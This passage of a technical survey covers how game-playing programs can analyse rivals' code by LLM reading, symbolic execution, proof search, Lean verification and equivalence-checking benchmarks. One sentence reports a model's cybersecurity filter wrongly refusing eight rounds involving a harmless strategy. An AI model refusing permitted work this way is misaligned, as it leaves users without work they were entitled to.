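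They did less well in a foraging task, in which two agents on a grid have to reach each piece of food and load it at the same moment. Individual episodes came close to the best observed score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages. Some revisions produced programs that crashed. The system returned the highest-scoring programs, which came from the sixteenth step.

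These results are weak evidence for reading alone. A program for one of the three simple games can be a fixed choice among three actions, which is trivial to interpret, and the payoff table already shows which outcome both players want. The model also saw the result of running its program against the other one, and no experiment withheld the source code for comparison. Lin and colleagues justify sharing raw code mainly for settings where nobody has a reason to deceive, such as fully cooperative tasks, but rivals in a program game may well have such a reason.

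The models in SPARC and in Lin and colleagues' work date from 2024 and 2025. The closest evidence on newer models concerns strategies written in plain English. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), a language model reads both players' strategies and applies the first player's to the second's, and the first player then either splits a sum of money with the second or keeps it all. Glass sees this as the natural end point of program games. An entrant today could submit a program that sends the opponent's code to an AI agent and acts on the agent's summary. He argues that the summary would then determine what the program does, making the code around it superfluous.

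He had Claude Opus 4.6 decide all 81 pairings of nine strategies, then repeated this with two later models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. The five disputed decisions all turned on borderline classifications, such as whether one strategy's conditions amounted to a norm of reciprocity. This agreement doesn't show that the decisions were accurate, because the model's reading determines the move in this game, so there is no independent run to check it against. At least 25 of the 81 decisions were also easy, because one of the two players always shared or always took regardless of the other's text.

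A model that reads its opponent's code avoids the endless regress that arises when two programs run each other. Duclaux and colleagues concentrate on programs that search for proofs instead of simulating for the same reason. When two of Glass's players each promise to share if and only if the other would, sharing and taking are both consistent outcomes. The models chose sharing, but Glass points out that this comes from the model doing the interpreting and isn't guaranteed by the strategies. A different interpreter could settle on taking.

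Glass expects a model to recognise the same strategy in different words, where a text comparison would fail, but also to misread a cooperative strategy occasionally. He uses a sum of 60 and a payoff that rises more slowly as the amount grows, so a player gains about five times as much when another shares with it as it loses by sharing itself. An author therefore has good reason to write a strategy that others will read correctly. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters also wrongly refused eight rounds, all involving the same harmless strategy, and an older model had to decide them.

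Newer models can also use a description of an opponent's program once they have one. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), language models played computer-generated betting games against fixed programs written by other models. Disclosing the program's strategy raised the player's result by about 0.7 chips per game, and the gap between the strongest and weakest models was about 3 chips. This shows the value of a correct description, but not how often a model would extract one from hostile code.

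### Predicting a Core War program's strength from its text

Reading can also help a player estimate a program's general strength without working out its moves. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) using Core War, a 1984 programming game. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other, and the last one running wins. Warriors can overwrite their own code and their opponents', so a small edit can completely change the result of a battle.

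Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to evolve many warriors, and defined a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beats or ties with. Measuring it takes 317 simulated battles of 80,000 steps each. To predict generality from the source code, they used an embedding model to convert each warrior's code into a list of numbers, then fitted a linear regression from those numbers to generality. On warriors held back for testing, the prediction accounted for 44% of the variation in generality with a small embedding model (R² = 0.442) and 46% with a larger one (R² = 0.461).

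An R² of 0.461 corresponds to a typical error about 27% smaller than that of someone who guesses the average for every warrior. That is a moderate result, but notable for a method that neither runs a program nor traces its logic. The method is limited as a model for program games because it predicts generality, which is an average over hundreds of opponents, rather than who wins a particular battle. The same evolutionary process also produced both the training and the test warriors, so an unfamiliar style of program could be harder to judge. Kumar and colleagues suggest using such predictors to save compute by discarding weak candidates before simulating the rest, and perhaps eventually to skip the simulations altogether.

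## The case for symbolic execution and proof

The case for symbolic execution and formal proof is that they can establish a fact about every input at once, which is worth more than any number of runs. They can show, for example, that a strategy never defects against a player who has always cooperated. A run shows what a program does on only one input, and a model's reading of the code is a judgement that may be wrong.

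In an iterated game of 200 rounds, a billion test runs still leave almost all possible histories untried. In a one-shot game, a general finding also stays valid longer than a test result, because a player who has shown that the rival ignores comments can change its own comments without running the rival again.

Duclaux and colleagues add a game-theoretic argument. Suppose each player sees only how the other's program behaves on some test inputs, and can always swap in a program that passes the same tests and then makes any move in the game. They prove that, if the players don't randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the underlying game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Tests can support cooperation only if a program can't distinguish the real input from a test. The argument doesn't apply to a player who can run a rival's final code on the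 exact source it will face, because that test is the same as the game.

### Finding a hidden branch

The following strategy plays tit-for-tat, except that it defects in round 50 if the other player has never defected:

```python
def hidden_branch(opp_moves):
    if len(opp_moves) == 0:
        return "C"
    if len(opp_moves) == 49 and "D" not in opp_moves:
        return "D"
    return opp_moves[-1]
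```

Here `opp_moves` lists the past moves of the player who is analysing the strategy, so it has 49 entries in round 50. An ordinary run needs an actual list, but a symbolic executor uses unknowns, with *n* for the number of past moves and *m*₁ to *m*ₙ for the moves, each C or D. When it reaches an `if` that depends on these unknowns, it follows both branches and records what each one requires of them. The requirements along one route through the program make up that route's path condition.

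The player wants to know whether the strategy can return D to someone who has never defected. The executor adds that requirement to each path condition and passes the result to a solver such as Z3, which can handle conditions on numbers, lists and text.

| Path | Path condition | Move returned | Can it return D to a player who has never defected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First `if` holds | *n* = 0 | C | No |
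| Second `if` holds | *n* = 49, and *m*₁ to *m*₄₉ are all C | D | Yes, after 49 cooperations |
| Neither holds | *n* > 0, and either *n* ≠ 49 or some move is D | *m*ₙ | No, since *m*ₙ would have to be both C and D |

On the second path the solver returns a history, which the player can confirm by running the strategy on it. On the other two it finds that no such history exists. The strategy therefore defects without provocation only in round 50.

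The player can use this by defecting in round 49. Someone who always cooperates gets 3 points in round 49 and 0 in round 50. Someone who defects in round 49 and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and 0, because the strategy defects in round 50 either way. The rest of the match is the same, so the defection gains 2 points.

A simpler test, playing 50 rounds against a constant cooperator, would also have found this branch, although the ten rounds used in SPARC would not. Random histories would almost never reach it, since 49 random moves are all C about once in 5.6 × 10¹⁴ attempts. But if the trigger were changed so that the strategy defects in round 50 when the player's only defections came in rounds 7 and 31, the constant cooperator would miss it. A symbolic executor would still find the branch, and the solver would still return a history that reaches it.

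### Path explosion, loops and hashes

The example has only three paths because the executor treats Python's `in` operator as a single condition on the whole list. If the author had counted defections in a loop with an `if` inside it, each past move would split every path in two. By round 50 there would be 2⁴⁹ paths, and a tool that checked a million per second would need about 18 years. This growth is called path explosion. Tools can merge paths that leave the program in the same state. That works well here, because 49 moves can contain only 50 different numbers of defections, but it helps much less if the strategy stores the order of the moves.

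Loops also need bounds. If the user limits each loop to 20 iterations, a result of "no unprovoked defection" covers only the first 20 rounds, and the program could still defect unprovoked in round 50. The length of the match is a natural bound in an iterated game, but a one-shot program that scans its opponent's source character by character may need thousands of iterations.

The hash program from the first section has only two paths, and it defects when the SHA-256 digest of an unknown text begins with "00". An executor can write the digest as a formula, but the solver then has to work backwards through a function designed to prevent this. Guessing is easier, since finding a matching text takes about 256 tries on average. If the program defected only when all 64 digits matched a stored value, no known method would find a matching text. Running the program on the player's own source would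 still show immediately whether it defects against that player.

Symbolic execution can treat a random draw as another unknown. The solver can then show that a defection is possible, but a player choosing a reply also needs to know how likely it is.

Python also lacks a widely accepted symbolic execution tool, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*. Of the two tools they discuss, CrossHair requires the programmer to declare the type of every argument, and treats data types it can't handle as whole numbers or text. PyExSMT can't handle classes, exceptions or calls to outside functions. The strategies in the Axelrod library are classes, so PyExSMT couldn't analyse them as written.

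### Running real and symbolic values together

Concolic execution, whose name blends "concrete" and "symbolic", avoids some of these problems. The tool runs the program on a real input and records the symbolic condition at each branch. It then negates one condition, uses the solver to find an input that satisfies the new set of conditions, and runs the program on that input.

Suppose the round-50 strategy checks for defections with a loop that stops at the first D, and the tool starts from 49 random moves. If the first defection is the third move, the run records *m*₁ = C, *m*₂ = C and *m*₃ = D. The tool reverses the last condition, the solver sets the third move to C, and the tool leaves the later moves unchanged. Each run removes one defection, and a random history has about 25, so the tool reaches the all-cooperative history and the hidden defection after about 25 further runs.

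A hash no longer stops the analysis, because the tool has a real input and can compute its digest. It then uses that value to explore the code that follows. But it misses code that runs only for other digests, unless a later input happens to reach it. The analysis therefore can't establish claims about all inputs, though it is still a very efficient way to choose test runs.

### Language models as path solvers

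A language model can try to do the solver's job without needing the conditions in a form that Z3 accepts. Wang and colleagues tested nine ordinary models and five reasoning models on this task, all from 2025 or earlier.

In the first task, the model received one complete path through a Python program and had to supply an input that follows it exactly. The 509 paths came from solutions to 210 programming-contest problems and averaged 233 statements, 103 of them branches. In the prompt, Wang and colleagues marked which way each branch went and numbered the loop iterations. They removed this information in a variant.

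In the second task, the model had to sort 2,010 paths into three classes: paths that some input can follow without error, paths that lead to a division by zero, and infeasible paths, which no input can follow. Two annotators had labelled them by hand. Here are the results for six of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Correct input for the path | Correct input, without branch outcomes or loop counts | Paths classified correctly | Infeasible paths recognised | "Infeasible" verdicts that were right |
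|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 65.6 | 20.0 | 43.2 | 79.8 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-thinking (reasoning) | 65.0 | 12.0 | 29.1 | 97.3 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 64.4 | 13.9 | 36.2 | 96.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.8 | 13.9 | 61.3 | 14.3 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 45.6 | 15.3 | 82.9 | 6.6 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.4 | 5.9 | 68.3 | 34.9 | 23.8 |

The best models solved about two thirds of the paths in the first task, and a player can check each answer by running the program. Long paths were the main obstacle. The leading reasoning models solved more than 60% of paths with 10 to 50 branches, but beyond 50 both kinds of model mostly solved less than 40%. A strategy that loops over 49 past moves with one `if` in the loop already makes about 100 branch decisions. Wang and colleagues also examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's failures and found that the most common cause, in 13 cases, was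 misunderstanding a Python library function.

The second task matters more for claims about all inputs, because such a claim requires showing that the bad paths are infeasible. No model did this reliably. Qwen3 had the highest overall accuracy, but always answering "division by zero" would have scored 71.9%, and Qwen3 recognised only about 17 of the 258 infeasible paths. DeepSeek-R1 found nearly all of them, but it called about 1,350 paths infeasible, over 1,100 of them wrongly. The reasoning models often abandoned correct answers. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 located the division by zero, kept reasoning, and changed its verdict to infeasible. A player can't check a verdict of "infeasible" by running the program, because the verdict doesn't supply an input to test.

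Wang and colleagues compared the models with CrossHair only on speed, because CrossHair can't target a given path. CrossHair took 13 seconds on average to generate tests that reached every line of a program. Thirteen of the 14 models took longer on a single path: o4-mini averaged 40 seconds and DeepSeek-R1 nearly six minutes. But CrossHair reached its ten-minute limit on one problem that o4-mini finished in 361 seconds.

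The third task used 255 functions from public software projects. Neither symbolic tool would run on these functions. The existing tests covered 81.1% of their lines. Adding a test by o4-mini raised this to 86.5% when the prompt listed paths to cover and to 85.9% when it didn't, so the list contributed little.

### Systems that divide the work

Several systems use a model to do part of a symbolic executor's work, and how far a player can trust their results depends on which part.

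In LLM-Sym, an earlier system by Wang and several of the same colleagues, a model translates the path conditions into code for Z3, which then solves them. A finding that no input satisfies the conditions is therefore as reliable as the translation. *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025) presents AutoExe, an engine that splits an analysis into separate paths and has the model reason about each one directly in the original programming language. This needs no language-specific compiler machinery, and it can handle code that a solver can't. Li and colleagues describe language models as approximate oracles, so when the model reports that a path can't misbehave, the player has the model's judgement rather than a proof.

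Cottontail, as Wang and colleagues describe it, adds a model to an existing concolic executor to help it generate inputs with a strict format. This would suit the analysis of rivals that parse their opponent's source, because a solver that picks characters to satisfy conditions rarely produces a valid program, and the parser rejects invalid ones. A mistake by the model usually wastes only one run, because the system actually runs the program on every input it proposes.

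Work on such hybrids continued in 2026. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) cites papers from that year on guiding symbolic execution with models and on using model-written code to get past "logic bombs", conditions planted to defeat the analysis.

### Programs that cooperate only on a proof

A submitted program can also search for a proof about its opponent during play and act on the result. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the simplest such program FairBot. It cooperates if Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and it defects otherwise. Axioms about numbers work here because logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

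What FairBot does against another FairBot is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.

Peano Arithmetic can prove from the two source codes that if there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, so both searches succeed. The same argument does not work for mutual defection, because a FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation and defects if it finds none. The argument for cooperation holds even if the two programs are written in different languages.

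FairBot also cooperates with a constant cooperator, which wastes 2 points. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits the constant cooperator. The proof about the constant defector needs stronger axioms. Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires showing that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. That requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which it can't prove about itself.

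These programs search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Critch and colleagues study versions that stop at *k* characters. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a bounded FairBot, and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses the two moves. With *k* = 10, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving that it always defects takes more than ten characters. With *k* at a billion, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

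For large *k*, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD looks more generous. In both cases, a bounded form of Löb's theorem makes the statement they try to prove self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues put such questions to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95% wrongly guessed that the search would find no proof, so human readers, at least, predict these programs badly.

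DUPOC rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. To prove that the hash program will cooperate with a particular DUPOC, the search has to cover the whole digest calculation. If *k* is too small for that, DUPOC defects against a program that was going to cooperate.

The obvious weakness is search time, since trying strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the programmer can choose the order. If two DUPOCs first try the proof that they will both cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues left open whether a working version with a smarter search could run on an ordinary computer, and how much the two programs could differ.

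### Machine-checked outcomes

Duclaux and colleagues moved this theory into Lean 4, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. They wrote the definitions and theorem statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code in about two months. A mistake by an agent can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel would reject the proof. A human reader still has to check that the ten definitions mean what they should.

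They then established the outcomes for a library of eight programs, with proofs written either by hand or by a model-driven agent working with the kernel. Of the 36 pairings, counting each program against itself, they settled 34 outright. Here are the results for four of the programs when *k* is large, with the row program's move first:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
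| Always cooperates | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Always defects | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| DUPOC | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CUPOD | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC exploits CUPOD but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it with a symmetry argument. In their proof system, swapping C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image, such as DUPOC and CUPOD, therefore always make opposite moves against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

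The formal work also exposed a mistake in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had marked "easy". It concerns a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Their answer was that DIMCID cooperates with a constant cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large *k* it defects against every program. If DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is true, because logic counts an if-statement with a false condition as true. A proof that DIMCID will defect therefore gives it the proof it needs to defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect. If specialists can get an easy case wrong, a model's informal reading of such code deserves little trust until it has been checked.

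The two unsettled pairings depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be. A simpler case with the same difficulty is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It clearly cooperates with DUPOC. But to confirm this, DUPOC needs a proof of at most *k* symbols that the opponent's search, also of up to *k* symbols, will find nothing. Nobody knows whether such a proof can be that short. If it can, both programs cooperate. If it can't, DUPOC defects against a cooperator. Like the language models above, DUPOC has the most trouble showing that something doesn't exist.

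A completed run is itself a proof about one input, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, so a long enough proof search can show everything that running could. Proof adds something when running gives no answer, as when two programs wait for each other's move, or when a claim covers many inputs. But the programs in the library rely on finite searches that are far too long for any computer to complete, so Duclaux and colleagues had to prove what the programs would do instead of running them. In a contest with a ten-second limit, a DUPOC that tried strings in alphabetical order would get the default move.

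In theory, it helps to search for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria in which players may randomise over the eight programs. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players choose it with a probability of at least 1/9. The researchers then gave the programs only partial information about their opponents, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the information concerned the opponent's behaviour, full cooperation became possible at an information level of 0.14 if the required probability was 0.5, and at 0.48 if it was 0.8. Programs that required certainty needed full information. These thresholds come from one small library of hand-picked programs, and the calculations assume that every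 proof search runs to the end.

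## The case for comparing an opponent with a known cooperative strategy

A player may only need to show that a rival's program behaves like one the player already understands, such as tit-for-tat, rather than predict everything it might do. In a ten-round match against tit-for-tat, the best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32 points. Steady cooperation earns 30 and constant defection 14. If a rival makes the same move as tit-for-tat on every history, these scores also apply against that rival, whatever its code looks like.

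### From identical text to identical behaviour

This approach repairs the main weakness of the copy-only cooperator, which defects against any rewording of itself. These two functions have different texts and play identically:

```python
def tit_for_tat(opp_moves):
    return opp_moves[-1] if opp_moves else "C"

def reworded(opp_moves):
    return "D" if opp_moves[-1:] == ["D"] else "C"
```

A simple partial fix is to normalise the texts before comparing them. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) parses each Python program into a syntax tree and prints the tree back as code, which removes comments and layout differences. A copy-only cooperator that compared these normalised texts would accept a copy with new comments, but it would still reject `reworded`, which it could accept only by comparing behaviour.

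A behavioural check can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose both players submit one-shot programs that cooperate if the check finds them equivalent and defect otherwise. If the check wrongly separates two equivalent programs, both defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. If it wrongly accepts a defector with probability *p*, the effect is the same as when the e-grounded Fair Bot cooperates outright with probability e, so defecting gives a higher expected payoff only if *p* exceeds 1/2. Cooperation can therefore survive a fairly unreliable check, provided the rival can't find a defector that passes more than half the time.

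The reference strategy has to be a plain one like tit-for-tat, not the checking program itself. If two checkers each had to work out how the other would behave, they would fall into the same regress as two programs that simulate each other. A player can avoid this by making the comparison before the game and submitting a program that contains only the conclusion.

### Differential testing

The simplest way to compare two programs is to run both on the same inputs and look for a difference. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) named this method differential testing and applied it to C compilers at the computer company DIGITAL. McKeeman wanted to use the millions of tests a computer can generate without someone having to work out the right result of each one in advance. If several compilers process the same test program and one gives a different result, that test may have exposed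 a bug.

Several of McKeeman's practical lessons carry over to a comparison with tit-for-tat:

- Tests have to get past the surface. Random characters rarely reached any part of a compiler beyond its first stage, so he built seven levels of test, ending with programs that resemble real ones. Any list of Cs and Ds is a valid history, so a rival that reads only moves poses no such problem. If the rival parses its opponent's source, however, random text will mostly trigger its error handling, and the player should test it on working programs.
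- Settings are inputs too. The first time McKeeman's team generated compiler options at random, they found a compiler that couldn't compile its own header files. A strategy may likewise read the length of the match or the player's source code, and agreement under one setting says little about another.
- A short failing test is more useful than a long one. Suppose the rival never forgives two defections in a row, and a random history of 150 moves exposes this. The player can delete moves for as long as the difference remains and will end up with D, D, C, which shows the rule almost directly.
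- Two results can differ and both be acceptable. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, and there is more than one good way to play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When a finite set of tests settles the question

In a ten-round match against a deterministic rival that ignores source code, the player can test all 1,023 histories. The player's tenth move comes too late to affect the rival's moves, so playing all 2⁹ = 512 sequences of nine moves shows the rival's move on every history. If the rival's moves always match tit-for-tat's, the two are the same strategy for a match of that length.

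A player with enough time doesn't strictly need a reference strategy, because the player could score all 1,024 sequences of ten moves against the rival and submit the best one. Comparison is more valuable in long matches. Over 200 rounds, a player can't test every sequence without knowing more about the rival, but may be able to recognise a strategy with a known best reply.

It helps to know how much the rival can remember. A finite-state strategy has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat has two states, "cooperate now" and "defect now". If two such strategies, with *m* and *n* states, differ at all, they differ on some sequence of at most *m* + *n* − 1 moves.

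To see why, group all *m* + *n* states by the move they make now. If there is only one group, both strategies always make the same move and so are identical. Otherwise, repeatedly split any group whose members lead to different groups after the same move by the other player. Each round of splitting either creates at least one new group or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, no later round will. There can't be more groups than states, so the splitting stops after at most *m* + *n* − 2 rounds, and two starting states that are still in the same group will never behave differently.

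For tit-for-tat and a rival with at most eight states, the nine-move bound gives at most 512 sequences. Eight moves (256 sequences) are in fact enough, because a strategy makes its opening move before it has seen anything. A rival that matches tit-for-tat on all of these sequences will play like it in a match of any length.

The player can't learn the bound on states from passing tests and has to get it another way. For example, an opponent might play tit-for-tat but count the other player's consecutive cooperations and defect after the seventh. This opponent needs eight states. A player who assumed it had at most three would try sequences of three moves, find no difference, and wrongly conclude that it was tit-for-tat.

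The contest rules can bound the number of states if they require entrants to submit strategies as tables. A deterministic strategy that looks only at the last two rounds has at most eight states, provided it assumes moves for the missing rounds at the start. Its state consists of both players' moves in the last round and its own move in the current one, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Reading the code can also give a bound. A strategy that keeps only a counter from 0 to 9 and one yes-or-no flag has at most 20 states. A limit on memory doesn't give a useful bound, since ten bytes can hold about 10²⁴ different values.

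Even a correct bound may be too large to use. The strategy in the previous section that defects in round 50 against a constant cooperator needs 51 states, one for each number of cooperations it has counted from 0 to 48 and two for ordinary tit-for-tat. The bound then requires trying about 2 × 10¹⁵ sequences. A player who can extract the states from the code can instead start both strategies together, note which pair of states they are in, and follow each pair forward under C and under D. There are at most 2 × 51 = 102 pairs, so the check takes at most 204 steps.

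### Equivalence checking with a solver

The player can run both strategies on the same unknown history, as in symbolic execution, and use a solver to search for a history on which their moves differ. For the round-50 strategy and tit-for-tat, the solver returns 49 cooperations. For `reworded` and tit-for-tat, it reports that no such history exists, which proves them equivalent up to whatever history length the player has allowed for. This is equivalence checking, an established practice in chip design. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the standard ways to confirm that a circuit still matches the design it came from. The survey also reports that simulation remains the dominant method, because formal tools struggle with the number of states in a large design.

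*Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) concludes that any analysis of whether two programs are equivalent must sometimes give a wrong answer or none. For a player deciding whom to trust, no answer is much better than a wrong "equivalent". In *Partial Contracts Suffice*, Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) tested a solver-based checker on 272 pairs of C programs, 125 of them labelled as different. Among the pairs it decided, the checker never proved a different pair equivalent, and it exposed nine pairs that the dataset had wrongly labelled as equivalent.

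The player also has to choose what counts as a difference. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) checks whether all the variables of interest end up with matching values. This is stricter than observational equivalence, which requires only that no larger program can tell the two programs apart by their output. Observational equivalence is the right standard for a game because an opponent sees only the moves, so two strategies can be equivalent even if they keep quite different records.

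### How well language models judge equivalence by reading

Language models can compare any two programs, including ones that a solver can't handle. Several benchmarks measure how often the models are right. None of these benchmarks uses game strategies, and in all of them the models only read the code.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, assembled 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. They asked 17 models for a yes or no, so guessing would score 50%:

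| Kind of pair | Best model | Best score (%) | Mean of 17 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C programs, with useless or useful code removed | o3-mini | 68.8 | 47.9 |
| Graphics-processor programs, restructured by a compiler | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 52.4 |
| Assembly code, rewritten by an aggressive optimiser | o3-mini | 84.5 | 65.8 |
| Python contest solutions, variables renamed | DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5 | 76.4 |
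| Python contest solutions, different algorithms | o3-mini | 84.2 | 67.3 |
| Python contest solutions, different algorithms and renamed variables | o3-mini | 83.2 | 67.0 |
| All pairs | o3-mini | 78.0 | 62.8 |

The best models were right more than 80% of the time on the Python categories, which are closest to game strategies. Models tended to call equivalent programs different when a tool had heavily restructured the code. On the graphics-processor programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It also made the opposite mistake when Li and colleagues removed one line that synchronises parallel threads. It called the two programs equivalent until it got a hint about what was missing.

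CETBench tests whether small edits mislead models. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, started from 4,800 pairs of Python contest solutions. Some pairs were identical, some solved the same problem differently, some contained one wrong solution, and some solved unrelated problems. They then made one to five edits to each pair, choosing from seven kinds, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Each kind has a harmless version and a version that breaks the program, and they ran the contest's tests to confirm the effect. These are the percentages of correct answers after the edits:

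| Model | Identical programs, one then broken | Identical programs, harmless edits | Different solutions to one problem, harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 0.2 | 98.0 | 86.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (7B) | 30.5 | 98.0 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 97.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 90.5 | 98.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0 | 90.5 | 54.8 |

The two small models largely judged by appearance, so they missed most of the broken copies. The word "brittle" in the title fits them better than the stronger models. With equivalent and inequivalent pairs weighted equally, GPT-4o scored 84.9% before the edits and 85.7% after, and GPT-5.1 went from 84.7% to 83.9%. GPT-5.1 tends to reject genuine equivalents, and even before the harmless edits it recognised only 57.1% of the different solutions as equivalent. The benchmark may be partly responsible, because Oza and colleagues left out the problem descriptions,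 and two accepted solutions can differ on inputs that the problem rules out.

The models also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Oza and colleagues read the models' explanations and often found that a model had called a broken pair different because the algorithms differed, and had overlooked the fault.

In a 2026 study of newer models, Saghatchian and colleagues applied one to five edits to 418 short Python programs and tested five models on 4,500 of the resulting pairs. Qwen3 (235B) judged equivalence correctly 99.7% of the time when it reasoned first, and 88.0% when it didn't. The models also had to identify which edit had changed the behaviour. Mistral Small, which scored 94.7% on equivalence, named the right edit in only 54.4% of cases, while Qwen3 managed 93.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (120B) 97.1%. A player needs this second ability to judge whether a difference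 from tit-for-tat matters.

Independently written programs are harder to compare. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Gheyi, Assunção and colleagues (2026) paired human solutions to contest problems in C++, Java and Python, and included the problem descriptions. On the easiest problems, the best of their nine models, o4-mini, accepted 83.0% of the equivalent same-language pairs and 5.5% of the inequivalent ones. On the hardest, those figures were 54.2% and 33.3%. In a separate set of 900 cases, o4-mini changed its answer between three identical runs in 18%. They also gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 81 cases that o4-mini had got wrong at least twice out of three. All three models failed on 24 of these. Because the cases were selected from o4-mini's mistakes, this isn't an error rate for the newer models, but it shows that asking another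 model doesn't always help.

A false acceptance rate of 33.3% is below the threshold of 1/2 for a one-shot game, but the figure comes from programs that nobody designed to fool the model. A rival who knows which model is the judge can write many versions of a defecting program, try each on the same model, and submit one that passes.

A model with tools can search for a test that shows two programs differ, instead of only judging whether they are equivalent. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) has a model read two programs and write tests intended to make their results differ. The system runs each test and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next one. This is differential testing with a model choosing the inputs, and it found differences that the existing unit tests had missed. The player can check a reported difference by running one test.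 Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the programs are equivalent, but the failed attempts are better evidence than a model's bare "yes" when asked if they are.

### Harmless variants and checking a property instead

Exact equivalence to tit-for-tat is much stricter than a player usually needs. The table below compares six rivals in a ten-round match. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, and the grim trigger defects forever after a single defection.

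| Rival | Histories on which it differs from tit-for-tat (of 1,023) | Never defects first | Points for steady cooperation | Points for the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, reworded | 0 | Yes | 30 | 32 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 256 | Yes | 30 | 42 |
| Grim trigger | 502 | Yes | 30 | 32 |
| Always cooperates | 511 | Yes | 30 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat, but always defects in round 10 | 256 | No | 27 | 30 |
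| Tit-for-tat, but defects in round 8 against a player who has only cooperated | 1 | No | 27 | 31 |

An equivalence check rejects the second, third and fourth rivals, although all three always cooperate with a cooperator. The last rival is the only one that a sample of histories could easily miss, because it differs on a single history that random sampling, as with the round-50 branch, rarely reaches. A cooperative player will produce that history.

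The alternative is to check only the property the player cares about, such as "never defects first". This takes little computation for a deterministic rival that ignores source code. Only one history in each round contains no defection by the player, so a single match against a constant cooperator is enough to check this, even over 200 rounds. A randomising rival requires many matches. For rivals too complicated to test this way, a player could use a model checker, which explores a system's possible states and looks for violations of a property. This requires translating the rival's program into a specification the tool can check, and *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for language models doing this with Python programs.

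But like SPARC's labels, the property does not cover retaliation. The best replies to the four rivals in the table that never defect first score between 32 and 50 points.

Charalambous and colleagues use a standard weaker than full equivalence but stronger than a single property. They point out that full equivalence is the wrong test for a bug fix, because it rejects the change the programmer wanted. In their example, a function shrinks a box but fails to reduce its height. The corrected version gives a different height, but this doesn't affect code that reads only the width, so they compare only the width.

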